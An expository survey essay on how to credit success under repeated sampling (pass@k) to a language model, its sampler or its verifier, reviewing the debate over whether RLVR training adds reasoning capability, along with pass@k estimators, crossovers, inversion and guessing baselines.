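# Crediting a capability to a language model alone or to the model with its sampler and verifier

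## The parts behind a success rate: generator, sampler and verifier

Researchers often test language models on hard problems by letting a model answer the same problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any answer is right. A model that is usually wrong on a single try can score well on such a test. The score also depends on a sampler, which may draw hundreds of answers from the model, and a verifier, often a program with the correct answer, which identifies the right one. Researchers disagree about whether to credit the success to the model alone or to the model with its sampler and verifier. The disagreement matters most for how they understand training, because later training added a capability if the model could not solve the problem before, but may only have made the solution more frequent if it already could.

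One problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, describes a town of 900 residents who each own a bag of candy hearts. Of these residents, 195 also own a diamond ring, 367 a set of golf clubs and 562 a garden spade. 437 residents own exactly two of the four things, and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four, and the answer is 73. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) printed a response that reaches 73, which they picked by hand from 2,048 samples. It came from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained (trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection) but not trained further. For illustration, we can assume that this model reaches 73 once in every 500 attempts.

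### One attempt, step by step

The generator, here the language model, proposes candidate answers. It receives the text of the problem and returns a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Normalising the scores turns them into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer, right or wrong, before the sampler draws one.

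Getting an actual answer takes a sampler, the procedure that draws outputs from the model's probabilities. The sampler picks a token and appends it to the text, the model scores the next position, and the loop runs until an end marker comes up or the text hits a length limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, survey the usual settings:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. With this setting the 500 attempts at the candy-hearts problem would be 500 copies of one answer.
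- Temperature divides the scores by a number t before the normalising step, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/t). A low t concentrates the draws on the favourites and a high t spreads them out.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest.

Yue and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The number of attempts is also part of the sampler, and they used up to 1,024 per problem on the AIME.

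"Once in 500" is therefore a figure for a model at particular settings. Top-p sampling can even reduce an answer's probability from small to zero, if the answer needs a token from the discarded tail. The best settings also change with the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred, since variety helps when only one of the hundred has to be right.

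The meaning of "generator" varies. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the model together with its sampling algorithm. Distinguishing the model from the algorithm makes it possible to ask which of them a success depends on.

The verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. For the candy-hearts problem, it extracts the final number from the candidate, compares it with 73 and returns 1 or 0. It ignores everything above the last line, so it can accept an answer whose working is wrong. In the printed Qwen answer, after two failed starts, the model adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the last line reads 73 and the verifier accepts the answer.

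An oracle verifier accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. Comparing a model's answer with the reference answer counts as oracle verification, because "answer" here means only the final number, not the reasoning. Other verifiers need no reference answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) checked formal proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can test every step. They checked programs with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A verifier can also be a second language model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

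Selection, the last step, means choosing one answer to return from all the candidates, using the verifier's verdicts if there are any. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. Without a verifier, selection can use a majority vote among the final answers. With one success in 500, a vote would almost certainly fail, because the correct answer, 73, would lose to any wrong number that came up more than once.

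### Who supplies the parts

In a test, the researchers choose the model, set the temperature, pay for the attempts and hold the answer key. In ordinary use, a company usually supplies the model and the sampler, the user sees one answer, and nobody has the answer key, since a user who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask. Chen and colleagues raise this difference for code completion, where a programmer who wants a line completed has written no unit tests for it and the tool should return only one suggestion.

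Some evaluations keep the system's verifier separate from the examiner's. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs. The system could run its candidates on public test cases, up to a fixed budget of tries, before committing to one final program. The researchers graded that program on the public cases and on further hidden ones. With a budget of 100 tries, the system succeeded on 44.7% of programs, compared with about 25% for the single most probable translation. The public tests were part of the system, and a user could have supplied them too. By contrast, when a researcher counts a mathematics problem as solved because one of 500 answers matches the key, the answer key serves as both verifier and examiner.

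It helps to report two numbers, coverage and returned-answer accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems in a test set for which at least one of k samples is correct. Returned-answer accuracy is the share for which the one answer the system returns is correct. If an oracle verifier is available when the system answers, the two are equal, because the system can return a candidate the verifier accepts. Without one, coverage is only an upper bound on returned-answer accuracy.

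Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of sample can affect a success rate. Their model Codex-S, trained on Python code, solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when they chose one that passed the unit tests. The generator and the number of samples were the same for both methods, so the 33-percentage-point difference comes from the selection step and the information it had.

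### Counting over many attempts

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the candy-hearts problem p is 1/500, and the formula gives:

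| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 256 | about 40% |
| 500 | about 63% |
| 1,024 | about 87% |

Getting to 99% would take about 2,300 attempts. Nothing about the model changes from one row to the next.

The formula holds for any process with a fixed chance of success. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies it to a twenty-sided die with one winning face. The die wins 5% of the time and has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker objects that people who use AI agents do not count this way, and that someone who tried ten times and succeeded once will call the product junk.

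Coverage is the average of pass@k over a test set, and pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while a second always solves one of them and never solves the others. Both have an average pass@1 of 10%, but at 50 attempts the first model's coverage is about 99.5% and the second's is still 10%. A model's average pass@1 therefore does not determine its coverage at larger k, and training can raise one while lowering the other. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve over k, and it presents single-attempt accuracy alongside coverage at 256 attempts.

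In practice nobody knows p. Researchers record n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator that most later work uses:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of k recorded attempts, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of sets with no success, and the estimate is one minus that share. If fewer than k of the attempts failed, every set contains a success and the estimate is 1.

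Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula gives too low a figure on average. With one success in 500 recorded attempts, that method puts pass@256 at 40%. The estimator gives 256/500, or 51%, because a random selection of 256 attempts has that chance of including the successful one. This doesn't contradict the 40% in the table, which assumed that the true rate was known to be 1/500. A model with that true rate would produce no successes in about 37% of runs of 500 attempts, and the estimate would then be zero. Over many runs of 500, the estimates average 40%.

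A single success is weak evidence about the success rate. One success in 500 attempts is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true p anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the attempts must be independent draws from the model's output distribution for the estimator to work, and n should be reasonably large relative to k.

Pass@k comes from code generation. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues, and used it to evaluate Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and the tests served as the verifier. They drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. On one problem, which asked for a function to undo a simple scrambling of letters, a single sample from Codex passed with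 a probability of only 0.005, or one success in 200, which gives a pass@100 of about 39%. They described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle "with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best of k samples, so the verifier's role was explicit from the start. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues reported a similar measure for mathematics, "test@N", the percentage of problems solved at least once in N guesses.

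### Training with the same parts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that a verifier marks right or wrong. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly took its rewards from a second model that predicted human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a checking function. The sampler draws an answer, the function compares it with the known one, and the reward is 10 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes rewarded answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Tulu 3* applied this to a model that had already had other training after pretraining. Others start directly from a base model, as *Olmo 3* (2025) did for one family of models, which makes it easier to compare the model before and after. *Olmo 3* also points out that the leading open experiments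 of this kind used models whose pretraining data had not been disclosed, which limits what they can show about where an ability came from.

RLVR uses the same generator, sampler and verifier as a pass@k test, but a success changes the model instead of just adding to a score. This is why large-k results interest people who train models. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flexibility Trap* that training can only reinforce a correct solution that the sampler draws. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem at a time in their training runs. At the candy-hearts problem's success rate of 1/500, a batch of eight has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer, so about 98 times in 100 the training would have nothing to reward.

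### Whose success is it?

Suppose that after RLVR the same model gets the candy-hearts problem right on most attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a central debate over whether such training gives the model a new capability or draws out one that was already there. The answer depends on how one interprets the model's single success in 500 attempts before the training.

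Current papers interpret it differently. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that a model which fails on one attempt may "still possess the latent ability to solve it given more tries". A latent ability here is one that a model has but rarely shows in ordinary use. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) prefers values of k between 2 and 32, on the ground that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. At k = 32, the candy-hearts problem has a pass rate of about 6%.

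Whether a model counts as capable of solving a problem can depend on the cut-off. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the k samples is correct. This problem, with a success rate of 0.2%, would most likely qualify at 1,024 attempts. Wang and colleagues, who work with 128 samples, would exclude it because they place a problem outside a model's capability if its success rate is below about 2.3%.

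When the pass rate is high only at large k, there are at least three ways to assign credit for the success. One is to credit the model alone, since the correct solution had a positive probability under the model before anyone sampled it. Another is to credit the model with its sampler, since a success rate is defined only at a given temperature and the high pass rate appears only with hundreds of attempts. A third is to credit the whole system, including the verifier and selection, because without them the correct answer is one of 500 samples and nobody can tell which. These answers differ in where they draw the system boundary, which separates what gets the credit from the conditions it works under.

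## The argument that success in many samples reveals latent ability

The best-known case for crediting the model alone comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. Their argument has four steps:

1. A problem is within a model's scope if any of k sampled answers to it is correct.
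2. With one attempt each, RLVR-trained models solve more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts each, the base models overtake them.
3. The problems that a trained model can solve were therefore already within its base model's scope.
4. So current RLVR brings out reasoning ability that the base model already had, and adds none.

The second step isn't enough to support the third. Pass@k curves show how many problems each model solves, not which ones, and a trained model could solve fewer problems than its base model but still solve some that the base model never does. Yue and colleagues therefore also compared which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20, including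 one that its starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues limit the conclusion to current methods. In a Q&A on the project's website, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base ("we're not making such a strong claim"), and they acknowledge that larger models and more training data could change the result.

### The evidence

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained a version of each by RLVR on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained version the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and the AMC, another school contest. As the number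 of samples grew, the base models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them on all six benchmarks. On Minerva (quantitative problems), the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

The pattern was similar in programming and in mathematics problems with images, though most of the starting models in those tests had already received other training after pretraining. The programming results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

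A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning behind successes on the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained correct reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven hard problems among these. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of the remaining six had at least one sample with correct reasoning, compared with four of six for the trained model.

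Six problems is a small sample, and the standard for correctness may have been lenient. Yue and colleagues present the candy-hearts answer as an example of a correct response, although it contains two errors that cancel out. But the equation behind it is right, so "lucky guess" would also be inaccurate. Later measures such as CoT-Pass@K also check the reasoning before counting an answer as correct.

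They also used perplexity to measure how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the base model gives the tokens high probabilities on average. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They conclude that the base model already contained this reasoning. But because perplexity averages over tokens, an answer that repeats phrases from the question and spells out easy steps will have a low perplexity even if its one decisive step was very improbable.

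A better point in the argument's favour is that the same test can detect expanded coverage. DeepSeek trained a 7B model on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model, a method called distillation. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's. If RLVR had expanded coverage by a similar amount, the test would have detected it.

### The choice of pass@k, and of k

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over majority voting and best-of-N, which returns the candidate with the highest verifier score, because both methods might fail to select a correct answer that the model had produced. They say they wanted to find the limits of a model's reasoning rather than estimate its practical usefulness. This makes sense for a question about the generator, since a bad selection method shouldn't count against the model.

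Yue and colleagues also concede that, with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce correct reasoning. In the Q&A, they put the chance per attempt at about 1/V^L, where V is the vocabulary size (about 30,000) and L is the length of the answer in tokens (over 200). That is less than 1 in 10^895. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any sequence of tokens has a non-zero probability under any language model. The same difficulty therefore arises with real models, and without a limit on k, every problem would be within every model's scope.

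They reply that the size of the probability matters. If a correct answer comes up once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, reinforcement learning might find it over millions of samples. At one in 10 billion, it almost certainly won't. Their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is a practical number to draw. This reply is sensible, and it suggests a principled cut-off, where an answer counts as latent if training could realistically find and reinforce it.

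In practice, the limit on the number of samples has moved. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that, with 64 samples, their RLVR-trained model solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed to solve. Yue and colleagues then drew more samples from the starting model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120. If the sampling budget can grow whenever a trained model does better, no result could count against the argument. A fair test has to fix the number of samples, k, in advance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does this, counting the boundary as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable "under the same large sampling budget".

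### Same help or different help

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six different RLVR algorithms. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested on 821 others. For GRPO, one of the six, the results on the test problems allow three comparisons:

| Help at test time | Base model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample each, no verifier | 10.2% | 25.1% | trained model ahead by 14.9 points |
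| 256 samples each, plus the answer key | 69.1% | 68.3% | base model ahead by 0.8 points |
| Base model: 256 samples plus the key. Trained model: one sample | 69.1% | 25.1% | base model ahead by 44.0 points |

If both models get 256 samples and the answer key, any difference comes from the generators. This makes the comparison a fair way to find out whether training has reduced a model's coverage. Here the loss is small, about seven problems out of 821, and models trained with three of the other algorithms ended slightly above the base model. The loss grew with longer training. After 450 steps, the GRPO model's pass@1 was 28.3% and its pass@256 was 63.9%, about five points below the base model's pass@256. The comparison cannot show how well either model would serve a user who has no answer key.

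They call the comparison in the bottom row the sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They report a gap of 42.6 to 43.9 points across algorithms, but their results table implies a range of 41.0 to 45.3. They treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound and conclude that current algorithms are far from reaching it.

Most of this gap comes from the extra samples and the answer key, not from differences between the two models. With 256 samples and the key, the trained model also rises, from 25.1% to 68.3%, which accounts for 43.2 of the 44 points. The gap therefore measures how much a trained model would gain if it got right on its first attempt everything that the base model gets right at least once in 256, not how much more the base model can do. That is a useful target for people who design training methods, but it may be unreachable,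 because some of the base model's successes may be luck and the trained model would not have the answer key.

### Moving the verifier from use to training

The 14.9-point gain with one sample each is the improvement a user would notice, and it comes from a model that used a verifier during training but doesn't use one when answering. For each training problem, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes a group of answers, here eight, and marks each one 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. It then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a score of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. These scores determine how much each update raises or lowers the probability of an answer, so the verifier's marks gradually change the model's weights.

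*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* gives a formula for an idealised version, in which the verifier marks every possible answer and a penalty keeps the model close to its base. If p is the success rate before training, the rate afterwards is

p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

where β grows with the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. In other words, training multiplies the odds of success by e^β. At the candy-hearts problem's illustrative rate of one in 500, the odds are 1 to 499. Multiplying them by 1,000 would give a success rate of 67%, with one sample and no answer key.

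After training, the weights hold more than a record of verdicts on particular answers. By step 450, the GRPO model's pass@1 had risen by 32.6 points on the training problems and by 18.1 points on the test problems, whose answers were not used in training. More than half of the improvement carried over to new problems. A verifier applied only when the model is used can pick out the correct answer to the current problem, but it doesn't improve the model's performance on the next one.

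Before training, the model needed hundreds of samples and an answer key to return the right answer. After training, it can often do so without them, but this counts as a new ability only if we credit the earlier successes to the whole system rather than to the model. Researchers have also built samplers that aim for a similar gain from a base model without training it, which makes it harder to argue that the gain must come from something new in the weights.

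### A task with twenty steps

The disagreement is sharper for long tasks. One participant in an online forum discussion of the paper proposed a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, where the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. With 1,024 attempts, pass@k would be about 0.1%, and an even chance of at least one success would take about 727,000 attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it would do so 82% of the time. The task would almost certainly count as outside the base model's scope at any budget that Yue and colleagues used, even though the base model could do every step.

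One reader replied that, because of this point, the paper did not change their view at all. Another disagreed, arguing that if reinforcement learning only makes single steps reliable, performance on long tasks still hits a ceiling, even if that ceiling is exponentially higher. A third participant answered that a model with a broad distribution can eventually produce any feasible text, so turning success at an enormous k into success on the first attempt is a significant achievement.

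The critic then distinguished a neural network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained to do sums gives a tiny probability to "duck" as the answer to 2 + 2, but the method of adding it has learned would never produce that answer. On this view, some correct answers in a huge sample come from the learned algorithm and others are noise, and "bringing out an ability" makes sense only for the first kind. The reply was that the paper's results do not depend on this distinction, since more varied answers alone could make a base model do better at large k.

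The distinction is useful, but the 20-step task isn't a case of noise, because each correct step comes from the model's ordinary way of working and complete success is rare only because the task is long. The one-in-a-million figure also depends on what the verifier checks. If it checks only the final result, the model needs about a million complete attempts on average, or roughly 21 million steps. If it checks each step and lets the model retry, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. The steps in real reasoning also aren't independent, because models sometimes notice a mistake and start again, as happened twice in the candy-hearts answer.

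Wang and colleagues tested a smaller version of the idea. They trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. In their example, training raises the success rate per step from 30% to 70%, which raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to about 17%. They call the result a genuinely new capability. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in their 128 samples, and a 92% chance in 1,024. With 1,024 samples, the same improvement would probably count as bringing out a latent ability.

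### When the crossover appears

Trained models do not always score below the base model when many samples are drawn. Yue and colleagues trained six models with different algorithms, and with 256 samples per problem, all six scored above the base model's 96.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. However, scores this high left little room for a difference.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on problems from six domains. On the AIME, the 7B base model overtook its trained version at k = 64, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On zebra puzzles, which require working out an arrangement from a list of clues, training expanded the coverage of both models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains fewer such puzzles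 than mathematics or code, so training teaches more new skills there and draws less on existing ones. They also found that a higher temperature or a larger top-p improved the trained models' coverage at large k. This counts against crediting the curve to the model alone, although Yue and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not close the gap between their base and trained models.

Some crossovers may be statistical noise. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required the trained model to be significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at a larger one, using a margin of error that covers the whole curve. On 1,000 problems, the four main trained models from the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues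 all showed visible crossovers, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B Qwen model met the requirement, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. The test often misses small differences, so the other crossovers may still be real. Yang estimates that detecting some of them would take thousands of problems.

The limit on answer length also affects whether a crossover appears. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small RLVR-trained model, showed no crossover with its starting model at a limit of 8,000 tokens. The starting model hit that limit on 31% of its answers and the trained model on 12%. At 32,000 tokens both usually finished, and the crossover was significant. On 1,060 new competition problems at the longer limit, Yang found significant crossovers for two 1.5B models and no significant loss for two 7B models.

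There are also cases in which training clearly reaches problems that the starting model did not solve at the same budget:

- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of puzzles with 128 attempts each, and all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.
- In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16.
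- *AuXSpec* (2026) covers a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 samples it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model, which had already had some later training. The trained model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one.

Zero successes in 32 × 1,024 attempts puts the average success rate below about one in 11,000, at the 95% confidence level. A defender of latent ability could still say that a million attempts might have worked, but this defense would no longer rely on the practical number of attempts that made the original argument persuasive.

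Yue and colleagues suggested that agents, which act over several turns and get feedback from their environment, might exceed the base model's limits. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some support. On one category of information-lookup tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model was 4 points ahead with 64. Usually the trained model leads with one attempt and the base model overtakes it with many. *KARL* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a search agent that scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with 16, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model would catch up with more.

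For released models, the evidence is closer to what Yue and colleagues found. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 such models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. The gains came mostly from finishing within the token limit and from getting the right answer more reliably. The trained models rarely solved a problem that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Even when they did, nine out of ten seemingly new reasoning steps in a checked sample also appeared somewhere in the starting model's answers.

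### Pass@k inversion

Training can leave a model unable to solve problems that it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calls this pass@k inversion and attributes it to the small groups of answers used in training. At a success rate of one in 500, almost every group of eight contains only wrong answers, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce because every answer gets the same score. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, and a rare correct answer can disappear before training rewards it. The idealised formula predicts the opposite, since it raises every nonzero success rate. On this account, the loss comes from sparse sampling rather than from rewarding correct answers.

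A simple change to training supports this explanation. The modified algorithm kept the model close to its base on problems that none of eight base-model samples solved, and trained as usual on the rest. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. Both are higher than for the base model and for ordinary GRPO, so inversion at these budgets is avoidable.

However, rarity is not the whole explanation. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that the same starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Its late loss came from 33 of the 1,060 competition problems, about 3%. On these it nearly always finished its answer, and more than half the time it gave the same wrong one. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine such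 problems, the model reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model mixes several solution strategies, and training changes only how often it uses each. Suppose that strategy A always solves the first nine of ten problems and never the tenth, while strategy B always solves the tenth and none of the others. If the base model uses each strategy half the time, its pass@1 is 50%. If training raises the use of A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89%, but the success rate per sample on the tenth problem falls from 50% to 1%, and the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 4 onwards.

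If each strategy solves at least one problem that no other strategy solves, raising pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. A crossover is certain if, in addition, the strategies that solve the hardest problems all do worse than average overall. If one of those strategies also does well on other problems, there may be no crossover.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each strategy has a fixed success rate on each problem. That assumption rules out training that makes a strategy work better, which is what happens in the 20-step task.

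A crossover can also hide gains, because the base model's lead at large k is a net figure. ProRL-1.5B failed all 128 attempts at each of the 33 problems, all of which its starting model had solved at least once. Yet it solved only about 22 fewer problems overall, so it must have solved about 11 that the starting model missed. More samples could reduce either number, but the base model's lead doesn't establish that everything the trained model solves could be solved before training.

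## Success by guessing, and how much of the work selection does

Some of a base model's successes at large k may be lucky guesses. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, someone who picks a number at random without reading the problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, whatever the correct answer is. With an oracle verifier to pick out the hit, many random guesses do much better:

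| Guesses (k) | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 128 | 12% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 64% |

If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guesser who never repeats a number has a 12.8% chance of finding the answer within 128 guesses and is certain to find it within 1,000. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, so a program that counts up from 0 would get full marks.

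On average, 1,024 random guesses per problem, with repeats allowed, would solve about 19 of the 30 problems from 2024. The base model solved 23 and its trained version 19. These totals alone can't rule out guessing, but they don't show that the models were guessing. A model's samples tend to cluster on a few answers, so 1,024 of them contain far fewer than 1,024 different numbers. When the researchers checked some of the rare successes by hand, they also found correct reasoning behind most of them.

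A single success is even harder to interpret. On the candy-hearts problem, a random guesser has a 39% chance of hitting the right number at least once in 500 tries, so one success would be unremarkable for a model with no mathematical ability. The model's working is better evidence because it contains the right equation.

Whether a benchmark is guessable therefore depends on k. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide that flags a test as moderately open to guessing if uninformed guesses would pass at least 10% of the time. The AIME is far below that threshold with one attempt per problem and crosses it at 106 attempts.

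### Comparing a model with a list of common answers

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how well guessing does on MATH, whose answers include fractions and square roots as well as whole numbers. Their guesser never reads the problem. It tries the k most common answers in the MATH training set, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8 and 0. With 1,000 guesses, it solves 73% of the 128 test problems. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on works about as well up to k = 100. Beyond that, the list of common answers does better because it includes fractions and negative numbers.

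Brown and colleagues had tested repeated sampling on the same 128 problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of them with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The list solves more problems with a tenth of the attempts, so the 57% is weak evidence that the model has a large hidden ability which a good verifier could unlock. All eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list.

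Yona and colleagues then read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best model to score below the list. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one problem, two cyclists, Josh and Mike, set off towards each other from homes 13 miles apart, and the model must find how far Mike has ridden when they meet. The model multiplied 2 by 5 to get 10 miles for Josh, wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which is the correct answer. Ten answers is a small sample, but the result differs greatly from what Brown and colleagues found for a stronger model on easier problems. Of 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school word problems, over 90% had valid reasoning.

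To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale a model's coverage against the list's coverage at the same k:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

A score of 1 means the model solves every problem, 0 means it only matches the list, and a negative score means it does worse than the list. At k = 1,000, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solves 97% of the problems and the list solves 73%, so the model's score is 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89. Pythia-160M solves 57% at k = 10,000. Its score is at most −0.59, because the list already solves 73% with 1,000 guesses and must solve at least that many with 10,000.

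Normalised coverage can be read as the share of problems a model properly solves, if on the rest it is right by luck at the same rate as the list. If that share is s, the model's coverage is s + (1 − s) × the list's coverage, and solving for s gives the formula. On this reading, Llama-3-70B properly solves 89% of the problems and gets another 8% by luck.

This probably underrates the model. The list never repeats an answer, while a model constantly does, so a model that guessed from the same list would have fewer hits. Because of this difference, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge, a score below zero doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge relevant to the problems. A model can have a better first guess than the list and still score lower at k = 1,000 because it keeps repeating that guess.

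They also tested taking the first few answers from the model and the rest from the list. For Llama-3-70B, ten samples and 990 guesses solved 91% of the problems, compared with 97% for 1,000 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten samples and 90 guesses solved 83%, the same as 100 samples. They suggest that models either "know" the answer or can do little better than informed guessing.

That claim is stronger than the results support. The list covers most of the problems that the other 990 samples solve, but this doesn't establish that the model solved them by guessing. The remaining gap of six percentage points is about eight problems. These are the most interesting cases for the latent-ability argument, because the model rarely solves them and their answers aren't common. Only reading the solutions could settle whether the model got them right by luck.

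Guessing matters more when there are fewer plausible answers. Yona and colleagues ran the same comparison on factual questions about people, places and works, with a separate list for each type of question. At large k, the lists overtook all four Google models tested. The list beat the model on questions about which position an athlete plays, which had only 52 different answers in the training set, but lost on questions about the names of people's children, which had 9,608.

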